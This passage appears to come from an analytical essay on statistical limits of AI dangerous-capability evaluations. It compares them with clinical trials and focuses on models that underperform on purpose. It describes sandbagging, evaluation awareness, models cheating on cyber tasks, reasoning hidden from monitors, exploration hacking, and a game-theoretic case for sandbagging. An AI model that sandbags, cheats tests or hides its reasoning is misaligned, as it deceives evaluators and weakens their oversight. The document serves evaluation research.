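Repeated attempts can produce a false success if the check on each attempt is unreliable. If the scoring software wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, then 1,000 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. The evaluators can deal with this by inspecting the success and reproducing it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the value of doing so with a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds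 that the model has the capability. If the procedure yields a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds by 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. Kaur argues that a failure to find a rare behaviour, however many prompts the evaluators used, barely changes the odds that some other procedure could elicit it.

Three kinds of apparent success need particular care. The model may have memorised a published solution, in which case it should do much worse on a new variant of the task. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators need specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation, before they exclude a task, because an unexpectedly high score could also be real. The model may also have cheated by reading the answer from a leftover file or altering the scoring script, which the transcript will often show. Breaking into the scoring system may itself be evidence of a cyber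 capability, though a different one from the one being tested. Finally, the model may have guessed. Twenty random guesses at a question with four options will include a correct answer 99.7% of the time, but a long random string hidden on a server is practically impossible to guess.

One success is not enough to show that a model meets a threshold such as solving 40% of tasks. Evaluators who try 20 configurations have to retest the best one on new tasks, because the highest score is partly luck.

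False positives also cause harm. They can delay a useful model, lead the developer to add safeguards that block legitimate security researchers, or make people less willing to believe the next warning. Kaur's framework shows why evaluators can't just adopt the most sensitive procedure. If a procedure gives a positive result for 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, evaluators can't use its results to distinguish between them.

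A simple calculation gives the costs their proper weight. Let q be the probability that the model is above the threshold, L the cost of a miss and K the cost of a false alarm. Extra safeguards are worthwhile when qL is greater than (1 − q)K, which is to say when

q > K / (K + L).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards once q, the probability that the model has the capability, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If false alarms did no harm, the cut-off would be zero, and testing would be pointless because every model would need the safeguards. A false alarm is also easier to correct, because the evaluators can repeat the test on fresh tasks while temporary safeguards are in place, whereas a missed capability may stay unknown until somebody uses it.

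### Stopping because nothing has turned up

Stopping after a verified success is fairly safe because the evaluators have already answered their question. Their estimate of the capability may be too high, as in a trial that stops early for efficacy. They also learn less about everything else, including whether the model has reached a higher threshold that would call for stronger safeguards.

Stopping because no dangerous capability has been found is much riskier than stopping because one has, and a clinical trial's futility rule is a poor guide for it. A drug normally goes no further after investigators stop its trial for futility, but a developer may release a model after evaluators stop for the same reason. The rule for evaluators should therefore let them continue for longer than they planned but not stop sooner.

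The closest medical precedent is the study of side effects, where the more serious mistake is also to miss something. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine results from several studies, warns that seeing no adverse events does not show that a treatment causes none. It recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. By the *rule of three*, if an event doesn't occur in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n.

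The rule of three follows from the chance of seeing no events in n independent observations. If an event has probability p each time, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. The approximation works well when n is larger than about 30.

Suppose a model fails a hacking task 60 times in a row under one configuration. The upper limit on its success rate is 3/60, or 5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 further independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the model never succeeded in testing. The table gives the same calculation for longer runs of failures.

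| Failures with no success | Upper 95% limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The true rate may be far below the limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved event seem more frequent than it is. The limit also assumes that attempts are independent, but runs of the same model may share a cause of failure.

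Even 30,000 failures would put an upper limit only on the success rate of the configuration that produced them, because a different prompt or tool has its own success rate. But if the evaluators divide their 60 attempts equally among 20 configurations and every attempt fails, each configuration has only three failures, which are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The evaluators would have a reasonable limit on the average rate across the 20, but an attacker would use the configuration with the highest rate.

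The quality of the search can matter more than its length. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of those with acceptable risk. One unsuccessful campaign would then be nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. An ordinary benchmark designed to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But evaluators seldom know how often their campaign would succeed against a dangerous model, and they can estimate this only by trying it on models known to have the capability.

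Long tasks raise another problem. A record in which every attempt failed can mean very different things depending on what an attacker loses with each failure. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse a published record in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

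If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, like a network intruder who is thrown out after each mistake, the record covers at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, like an intruder who keeps a foothold, the same record covers only 10.

To see why the numbers differ so much, let p be the chance of passing each milestone and B the number of attempts. When p is small and failures erase all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, so its chance of finishing is roughly Bp⁴. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24, so doubling the number of attempts multiplies that chance by about 16.

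Both results depend on assumptions that the test does not check. The agent must not find another route or skip a milestone, and its chance of success at each milestone must never exceed the rate from the prepared state, even after it has learned from earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone-based estimates can understate how often models complete the whole task.

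### What existing stopping rules guarantee

Under METR's procedure, evaluators who have fixed the spurious failures may stop after dealing with the five most important types of failure, if new types are replacing them. This rule sets a minimum amount of work but doesn't estimate the probability of missing a capability. The evaluators also decide what counts as a type, so a team that uses narrow categories can deal with five quickly. If new failures keep appearing as old ones disappear, the model may still be improving when the team stops. METR doesn't expect evaluators to rule out that another team could, within a week, try 100 strategies and find one that greatly improves performance.

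A plateau rule ends the search when recent changes have stopped raising the score. Suppose each new idea has a 10% chance of a large improvement. Five ideas in a row will still fail 59% of the time, and the chance of an unbroken run of failures falls below 5% only after 29 ideas. This calculation treats ideas as random draws from a fixed pool, but a team that has run out of prompts to try may not yet have considered a new tool. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that fixed token budgets can increasingly understate capability as models advance, so a stopping point that was adequate for last year's model could be too early for its successor. They recommend reporting performance across a wide range of budgets, which at least lets readers see whether scores were still rising.

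*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee. The method is related to a way of estimating the share of animals that belong to species not yet found in a survey. If 5 of 1,000 animals are the only member of their species in the sample, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 5 in 1,000. The paper applies this reasoning to the ways an AI system fails. After each test, the developer updates an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a new kind of failure, and can stop testing when the bound is low enough. The bound is *anytime-valid*, which means it holds however often the developer checks it and whenever they choose to stop.

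The basic version requires test inputs drawn at random from the inputs the system will receive in use, though an extension allows for known differences. It therefore suits ordinary use better than attacks, because attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs. Even with a bound of 0.1% per session, up to about 1,000 of the next million sessions could contain a kind of failure that never appeared in testing.

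AISI's optstop tool has a narrower purpose, which is to end repeated runs early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its two rules. By default, the tool stops when the 97% credible interval (a Bayesian range for the average success rate) is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. If that would take too many runs, it can also stop when the interval is barely narrowing. This plateau in uncertainty doesn't show whether better elicitation would raise the score.

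Pilditch recognises that stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop requires an interval one-fifth the usual width, so a chosen width of 5 points becomes 1 point. The interval may still run from 0% to 1%, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

Optstop guarantees a narrow interval, but not that the interval will contain the true value at the stated rate. In one set of simulations, intervals with a nominal coverage of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Optstop also assumes that the order of results carries no information, which would be false if evaluators improved the prompt halfway through.

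*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the search itself. Its method lets an auditor choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time. The statistics work like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against a hypothesis at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis if the stake reaches that level.

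Zhou and colleagues test two opposed hypotheses. The first is that the system performs adequately on every sufficiently large group of inputs, and the auditor declares a failure by rejecting it. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a preset budget of tests, and the auditor passes the system by rejecting it. The auditor can declare a failure as soon as the evidence is strong enough, sometimes after only 20 observations. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used the whole budget. Capability evaluations need the same asymmetry, so that evaluators can stop early if they find a capability but must otherwise finish the planned tests.

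A pass applies only to that auditor's strategy. It shows the system is robust in general only if the auditor would eventually find any failure that exists. In the experiments, weaker auditors with fixed strategies often passed systems that had a serious weakness.

The method was designed to find poor performance, and evaluators would have to adapt it to look for configurations under which a model performs dangerously well. That would be difficult because the guarantee covers only groups that make up a minimum share of all inputs (5% in the experiments), and there is no agreed way to say what share of all possible prompts and scaffolds one clever scaffold represents. Flexibility can also reduce power. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation with 20 looks, a betting method detected the real effect 72% of the time and the group sequential boundary detected it 86% of the time, although the betting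 method did better under continuous monitoring.

### Reversing the hypothesis

A different approach is to change what the developer has to prove, as in medicine's non-inferiority trials. These trials are designed to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. A company testing a new antibiotic might set a margin of 10 percentage points in the cure rate. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least that much, and the company must reject it to succeed. If the trial is too small to reject it, the company has not shown that the drug is non-inferior.

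The same reversal would start from the hypothesis that the model is at or above the 40% threshold. With 50 tasks and a one-sided 5% test, the developer could reject that hypothesis only if the model scored below 40 − 1.645 × 6.9, or about 29%. A model that scored 38% would not pass, even though its score is below the threshold. A configuration with a true score of 55% would score low enough to pass only about once in 10,000 tests.

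Trial statisticians already use similar reasoning to judge futility. Sokolova and Sokolov describe testing the hypothesis that the treatment has a clinically meaningful benefit and stopping if there is strong evidence against it. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues ask that uplift studies that find no significant effect include an equivalence test, in which researchers must show that the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

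Reversing the null hypothesis also changes how evaluators should handle multiple tests. To claim that all 20 configurations are below the threshold, the developer must reject the null hypothesis for every one. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because the developer can make the claim wrongly only by clearing a dangerous configuration, and the chance of clearing any given dangerous configuration is at most 5%. Testing more configurations now makes the model harder to clear, whereas under the Bonferroni correction it made a dangerous model harder to detect.

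Corrections for repeated looks at the data are essential when the test is meant to show that a model is safe, because a developer who keeps adding tasks until the score is low enough has several chances to pass by luck. ICH similarly warns that changing the sample size can raise the error rate in a non-inferiority trial analyzed with conventional methods. The efficacy boundary is the right tool here because it limits the chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe.

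Testing the new hypothesis produces more false alarms. A model with a true score of 30% under its only configuration would pass just 41% of the time. If it had a true score of 20% under each of 20 configurations, and the results were independent, it would pass about 27% of the time. With 200 tasks instead of 50, the first figure rises to 91% and the second to nearly 100%. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test, whereas a small and imprecise test worked in the developer's favour under the original hypothesis.

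Capability evaluations share a well-known weakness of non-inferiority trials, which is that sloppy work can favor the sponsor. Missed doses and careless measurement tend to hide a drug's benefit in an ordinary trial, but in a non-inferiority trial they can help the sponsor by making two drugs look alike. Similarly, poor elicitation lowers the model's score and makes it easier to reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. The 5% error rate covers only chance variation in the configurations tested, not the shortfall from poor elicitation.

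The developer could allow for the shortfall by setting a lower threshold for the test. Barnett and Thiergart make the related point that safeguards must go beyond the capabilities an evaluation has demonstrated. In the earlier example, the best configuration the evaluators tried scored 25 points below the one they missed. To leave that much room under a 40% threshold, the developer would have to show that the true score was below 15%, which requires the model to solve no more than 3 of the 50 tasks. For a drug, earlier trials of the standard treatment against placebo can help justify the margin. Evaluators could look at how much later work raised the scores of older models, but a new model may have more room for improvement than any of them.

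## Models that underperform on purpose

A lower threshold provides a margin for configurations that the evaluators failed to find. It gives much less protection against a model that deliberately controls its score, because a model that can keep its score below 40% can probably keep it below 15%. Clinical trials use blinding to guard against subjects knowing too much about the study, but that is a milder problem.

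### What blinding protects against

In a blinded trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or the placebo, and often their doctors don't either. Knowing would change how they behave. Patients who learn they are taking the placebo may drop out, start another medicine or report feeling no better.

Let b₁ be the average effect of patients' expectations on the outcome in the drug group, and b₀ the same effect in the placebo group. If δ is the drug's true average effect, the trial measures

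δ + (b₁ − b₀).

Blinding leaves the expectations in place but makes them alike in both groups, so they cancel.

Blinding often partly fails. Patients who get a dry mouth may guess that they are on the real drug, and if they then expect to improve and say they have, the drug looks better than it is. But expectations shift a pain score more easily than a laboratory measurement. Few patients try to get the drug approved or rejected, and any who did would be a handful among several hundred.

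The counterpart in AI testing is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test can stop short of an exploit it can write, possibly because of the consequences of a high score. The same model attempts every task, so holding back affects the whole sample. Evaluators also have no placebo group whose result they could subtract. They compare one score with a fixed threshold, and if the model holds back w percentage points under configuration c, they measure p(c) − w instead of p(c).

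### Why more data does not help

Suppose a model could solve 55% of the cyber tasks but deliberately solves only 30%. Adding more tasks would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure without reducing the 25-point gap. The same is true when the shortfall comes from a configuration the evaluators haven't tried.

A larger test can do harm when a model underperforms on purpose. If the developer has to show that a model scores below 40%, a model that averages 30% has a 41% chance of passing with 50 tasks and a 91% chance with 200. If that model is holding back 25 points, it could really score 55%, and the larger test has more than doubled the chance of clearing a dangerous model.

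Planned interim looks have the same weakness. The same 25-point shortfall appears at every look, so the looks agree and a monitoring committee sees a stable estimate. Stopping boundaries don't help because they guard against chance results, and this shortfall isn't due to chance.

Evaluators need to change the conditions to remove whatever is lowering the score. Trying 20 configurations helps only if at least one of them does this, and the cause of the low score determines which one will.

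### Refusals, trained-in failure and choice

The simplest cause of underperformance is refusal, which is usually visible in the transcript. Software around the model can also block a task before the model sees it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of its tests) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

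This caused trouble for independent testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the Claude Code tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Testers who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with the older model's answers. Through the API, the same prompts produced a refusal, and testers could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to the older model. Neither score would measure what the underlying model can do.

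A developer can also train underperformance into a model, sometimes by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it. Training that discourages open refusals may also leave a model that complies but does the job badly.

Developers may disclose a limit on a model in their documents but not tell users when it applies. jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, a digest of the system card, describes a safeguard that reduces capability on frontier AI development tasks without notifying the user and affects about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard is meant to prevent misuse, but an evaluator who encountered it would see only a low score.

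Finally, the model may hold back by its own choice. Anthropic considers this possible in its 2026 risk report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

More realistic tests could help here, because the model's choice depends on what it believes about the situation. They would not help with a blocked prompt, and they would probably help little with a model trained to fail at one kind of task regardless of who is asking.

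### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Models now often suspect they are in a test. In November 2026, OpenAI checked whether six of its models wrote down such a suspicion. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. The models can tell tests from real use fairly well, though they also suspect tests where there are none.

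AISI found an even higher rate in one of its pre-release tests. In 96% of episodes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. If blinding means that subjects don't know their situation, evaluators can mostly no longer blind such models.

It is less clear that this awareness lowers scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but that the effects on its behaviour were modest so far. Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These audits examined the model's conduct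 rather than its capabilities. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so the 43% could include cases in which the model behaved better because it noticed the test.

There is little evidence that models sandbag without any prompting. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can induce sandbagging with cues about consequences alone. But Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, looked in 13 open-weight reasoning models for a related behaviour, in which a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching, and did not find it. In most cases the models either behaved well out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging the test.

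In capability tests, the distortion that evaluators have measured often raises scores instead of lowering them. AISI gave cyber tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Such cheating raises scores, so evaluators can't assume that today's models generally play down their abilities. A model that cheats on ordinary tasks could still underperform where a high score would count against it, and few published tests can show whether any model does.

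### Reading the model's reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. This has given researchers an easy check for sandbagging, since they can look for a written plan to fail. The check works only while models need to write their plans down and can't easily control what they write.

Both conditions seemed fairly likely to hold in early 2026. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study that asked 13 reasoning models to alter their written reasoning in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases.

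By December, several of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model had solved this way would take about 6 minutes.

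Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

Reading a model's reasoning can even mislead a monitor. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a monitor and missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it could also read the full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor missed more, and in other tests the reasoning helped. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that needs long reasoning. But a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence of full effort than it was a year ago, so it matters whether evaluators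 can detect sandbagging without relying on transcripts.

### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested this with a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. These two were *password-locked*, or trained to do badly unless a particular string or format appeared in the input. With the password, the researchers could measure the hidden ability, which gave them a known right answer. To count as sandbagging, a model had to do at least 10 percentage points better with the password on at least one set of tasks.

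Of the two sandbagging models, Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. The three benign models were Baobab, Maple and Yew. The red team made Baobab overuse double negatives and Maple sometimes switch languages to cause false alarms. Yew was a copy of a small, honest model with inert layers added to make it look larger.

The blue team did not know which models were sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got two or three right on average. It correctly flagged Oak, but it gave each of the three benign models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging and wrongly concluded that only Cedar was fit to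 deploy. The scoring rules probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It mainly fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much the model's score rose. The team now correctly judged that Cedar was underperforming on purpose and that Maple was not, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak and still wrongly suspected Baobab and Yew, so it got two of the five models right. It had run out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks. When the researchers did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

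| Method | Sandbagging models | Benign models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar; suspicious but inconclusive tool errors in Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Little gain for Cedar; 8 points for Oak on hacking tasks | Some gained as much or more, even from unrelated text |
| Deception probes | Clear signal for Cedar; none for Oak | False alarms, partly from odd habits of speech |
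| Fine-tuning on one solution to the same task | Full performance from both | Some gains, including 10 points for Baobab on science questions |
| Fine-tuning on a different task | Useful against Cedar's broad underperformance, not Oak's narrow kind | Some gains here too |

The blue team had a trusted small model for comparison, but this did not solve the problem of false alarms. Honest models differed in which prompts they responded to, so one model's gain was a poor guide to what was normal for another.

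The false alarms matter less in a capability evaluation than they did in the game. If fine-tuning raises a model's score by 10 points, the evaluators can report the higher score, which a user with fine-tuning access could also reach, without deciding whether the model was hiding something. But they have to check that the training revealed an ability rather than taught one. In the game's tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Oak's gain of about 35 points also far exceeds the 13 points that its password unlocked.

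Another experiment gives evaluators some reason to prefer fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. The researchers used ordinary password-locked models and a sturdier kind they made with a technique called circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, and steering did not. On programming tasks, only forms of fine-tuning worked on the sturdier models.

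Training against refusals, one of those forms, recovered nothing from the sandbagging models in the auditing game, so it is unreliable as a general remedy. Training on the task itself worked in both studies, but both were small. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and built both of their sandbagging models from the same original model. They also warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal.

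### Signs in the pattern of scores

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a model or look inside it, so they have only its answers to go on. Neuropsychologists have long had the same problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. A *symptom validity test* might show a patient 50 pictures, then present each one again beside a new picture and ask which they saw before. Someone who remembers none of the pictures will get about 25 right by guessing, and will score 15 or lower only about 3 times in 1,000. A patient who scores that low has very probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

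This test is a closer precedent than blinding because it is designed for subjects who may want a particular result. It rarely misclassifies honest patients as faking, but it misses many who are, because even they seldom score below chance.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the method on three small language models. The preregistered study used 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately and required a significantly below-chance score in at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. None of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

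Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring certain letters, choosing E or F 58% of the time. Cacioli's instruction to do badly raised its accuracy by 33 points on physics questions where E was correct. Qwen and Phi, at least, had the knowledge needed to score below chance. When Cacioli asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%. The models evidently did not interpret "underperform" as "find the right answer and avoid it".

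In a preregistered follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the answer options to test whether Llama was choosing by letter or by content. Llama chose E in 51% of cases before the rotation and 50% after. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. The main planned test was inconclusive because the model gave the same letter to the same question only 37% of the time, and Cacioli had required 50%.

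A lopsided spread of answer letters might therefore be an easily checked warning sign. But it has appeared in only one small model under one blunt instruction, and nobody knows how often models that aren't sandbagging would show it. Cacioli expects that a more capable model that sandbags based on content would not show it.

Below-chance scores also can't reveal deliberate underperformance on some tests of dangerous capabilities. In a hacking task where the answer is a long random string, the chance of guessing correctly is practically zero, so no score can fall noticeably below it. A model that fails every such task on purpose gets the same score as one that can't solve any.

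Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, look for signs in the order of the scores. They model a rational agent that goes through 50 rounds of evaluation, choosing each time among five actions with average danger scores from 2.4 to 78.4. The agent wants to score high. If its running total reaches a safety threshold, however, it loses what it has gained and the game ends. If it stays below, it gets T′ further rounds without supervision. Its expected value is

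(expected reward during the evaluation) + P × T′ × 78.4,

where P is the chance of staying below the threshold. With T′ = 100, the later rounds are worth 7,840, while a threshold of 200 caps what the agent can keep from the evaluation at less than 200. Raising P by even 3 percentage points is worth more than that, so the best policy is to sandbag.

Dyer and colleagues then ask whether an evaluator could tell this agent from an incompetent one that always takes the safest action. Their test compares the probability of the observed sequence of scores under each explanation. In simulations with a lenient threshold of 500, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly, because the sandbagging agent still took some dangerous actions while the threshold allowed them. With a threshold of 100 and T′ = 100, the test was almost useless, because a strict threshold leaves the sandbagging agent little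 choice but to act like the incompetent one.

That is awkward for evaluators, since a threshold for a serious danger should be strict. Dyer and colleagues suggest not telling the agent how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it will have afterward. This would be partial blinding, though it is hard to maintain if the developer publishes its thresholds. The test also requires exact models of both the sandbagging agent and the incompetent one, and an agent that knew about the test might behave differently.

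### Changing what the model believes

Haroen and colleagues instead bring back something like a control group. They give one model the same questions under two conditions that differ only in what a high score would mean. Because the model's ability is the same in both, any large difference between its scores is performance it withheld.

The researchers had found no model that behaved this way by itself, so they prompted Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to imitate one. The questions were ordinary data-analysis problems, and the model never sandbagged when it received them alone. In the other condition, the researchers added a note presenting the questions as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities and warning that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. With the note, the model sandbagged on 43% of questions. It doubted the note in its written reasoning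 in about half of its attempts, and in those it nearly always answered honestly.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents written as if the note were true. Sandbagging rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it. Prompting alone had therefore missed more than half of the sandbagging the model would do once it believed the stakes were real.

Fine-tuning might have created the behaviour instead of revealing it. The best evidence against this comes from a related honesty test in the same study, which used a version of GPT OSS 120B already trained to have a misaligned tendency. Fine-tuning on relevant documents increased this model's misconduct, while unrelated documents had no significant effect. The relevant documents did not produce misconduct in the ordinary GPT OSS 120B. The researchers conclude that most of the effect came from the change in belief,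 though they can't rule out some change in the tendency itself.

The method can show that a model sandbags, but it can't rule sandbagging out. A model might show no difference because the documents failed to convince it or because it had too little reason to hold back. The comparison also requires harmless questions that the model will answer honestly. The purpose of a request to break into a server may be obvious however the evaluators present it, which would leave them without a baseline.

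### When fine-tuning removes sandbagging

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself has the best record in these experiments, and Clymer, in an essay for Redwood Research, explains why it might work in general. A model that sandbags must be following a thought such as "I should do badly here to appear safe". If training penalizes poor performance, the simplest way to improve the model's results is to remove that thought. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a few examples may be enough to teach it, just as a few examples can remove refusals. The results from single demonstrations in the auditing game fit this prediction.

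The argument depends on the model sandbagging in training as well as in the test. A careful model might hold back only on the few tasks with the greatest strategic importance, and none of these may be in the training set. Oak sandbagged in this way, which is why training on other tasks did not expose it. Clymer thinks ordinary training to improve the model will tend to remove broad sandbagging, while narrow sandbagging may leave a weak spot that stands out against the model's other abilities. But evaluators can spot this weakness only where they can predict how well the model ought to do.

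A model may also notice that it did not write the demonstrations. It could then imitate them faithfully during training and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. To counter this, Clymer suggests splicing human text into the model's own output at irregular points, so that the model can't tell which kind is coming next. Evaluators could also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

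Training must then penalise underperformance, which gets harder as models improve. A model that is better at a task than the people who demonstrate or grade it can match them and still hold back. Hacking tasks avoid part of this problem because a program can check whether the model found the hidden string, and evaluators can use reinforcement learning without human examples.

Reinforcement learning, however, strengthens only the strategies that a model tries. A model could avoid trying the good ones, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Clymer thinks evaluators can often manage this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model pursues it competently. Rare sandbagging may be harder to remove, because it barely affects the average result in training. This matters most when a single success would make the model dangerous.

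A developer could try to avoid these difficulties by arguing that its model is unlikely to sandbag. Clymer thought the models of the time were barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires and probably couldn't do it reliably. That argument is much harder to make for current models, given the rates of evaluation awareness in 2026.

Clymer regards experiments as the strongest support for fine-tuning. Evaluators can build a model that hides a known ability behind a password, apply their usual elicitation, and see whether they recover the ability. The auditing game and *The Elicitation Game* are both examples of this positive control for sandbagging. It can check recovery only up to a level of ability that the builders can bring out themselves. In both studies, researchers also trained the models to sandbag, so further training may remove that behavior more easily than it would remove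 a strategy that a model had worked out for itself.

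## Developers who benefit from a negative result

A model can also score low because the people testing it have little reason to push the score up. The sponsor of a drug trial usually needs a positive finding, so careless work tends to hurt the sponsor. A developer facing a capability threshold may prefer a negative finding, which careless work makes more likely even if nobody commits fraud.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg, and a trial will estimate this effect with a standard error of 1.7 mmHg. The trial has about an 84% chance of a significant result. If patients miss enough tablets to cut the average effect by a fifth, to 4 mmHg, the chance falls to 65%, so the sponsor has a good reason to train its clinics and follow up on missed doses.

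A model that would solve an average of 45% of the 50 cyber tasks with good elicitation is above the 40% threshold, but it has about a 20% chance of scoring below it through bad luck. If a clumsy scaffold reduces its successes by a fifth, to an average of 36%, the chance of scoring below the threshold rises to about 67%.

How much a positive finding burdens a developer depends on the developer's own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious new security projects and comprehensive logging of its AI development. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy.

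OpenAI also sets its thresholds internally. Its "High" threshold covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that open a new route. An internal group approves the threat models behind both thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI a score of only 25% for outside validation of these threat models.

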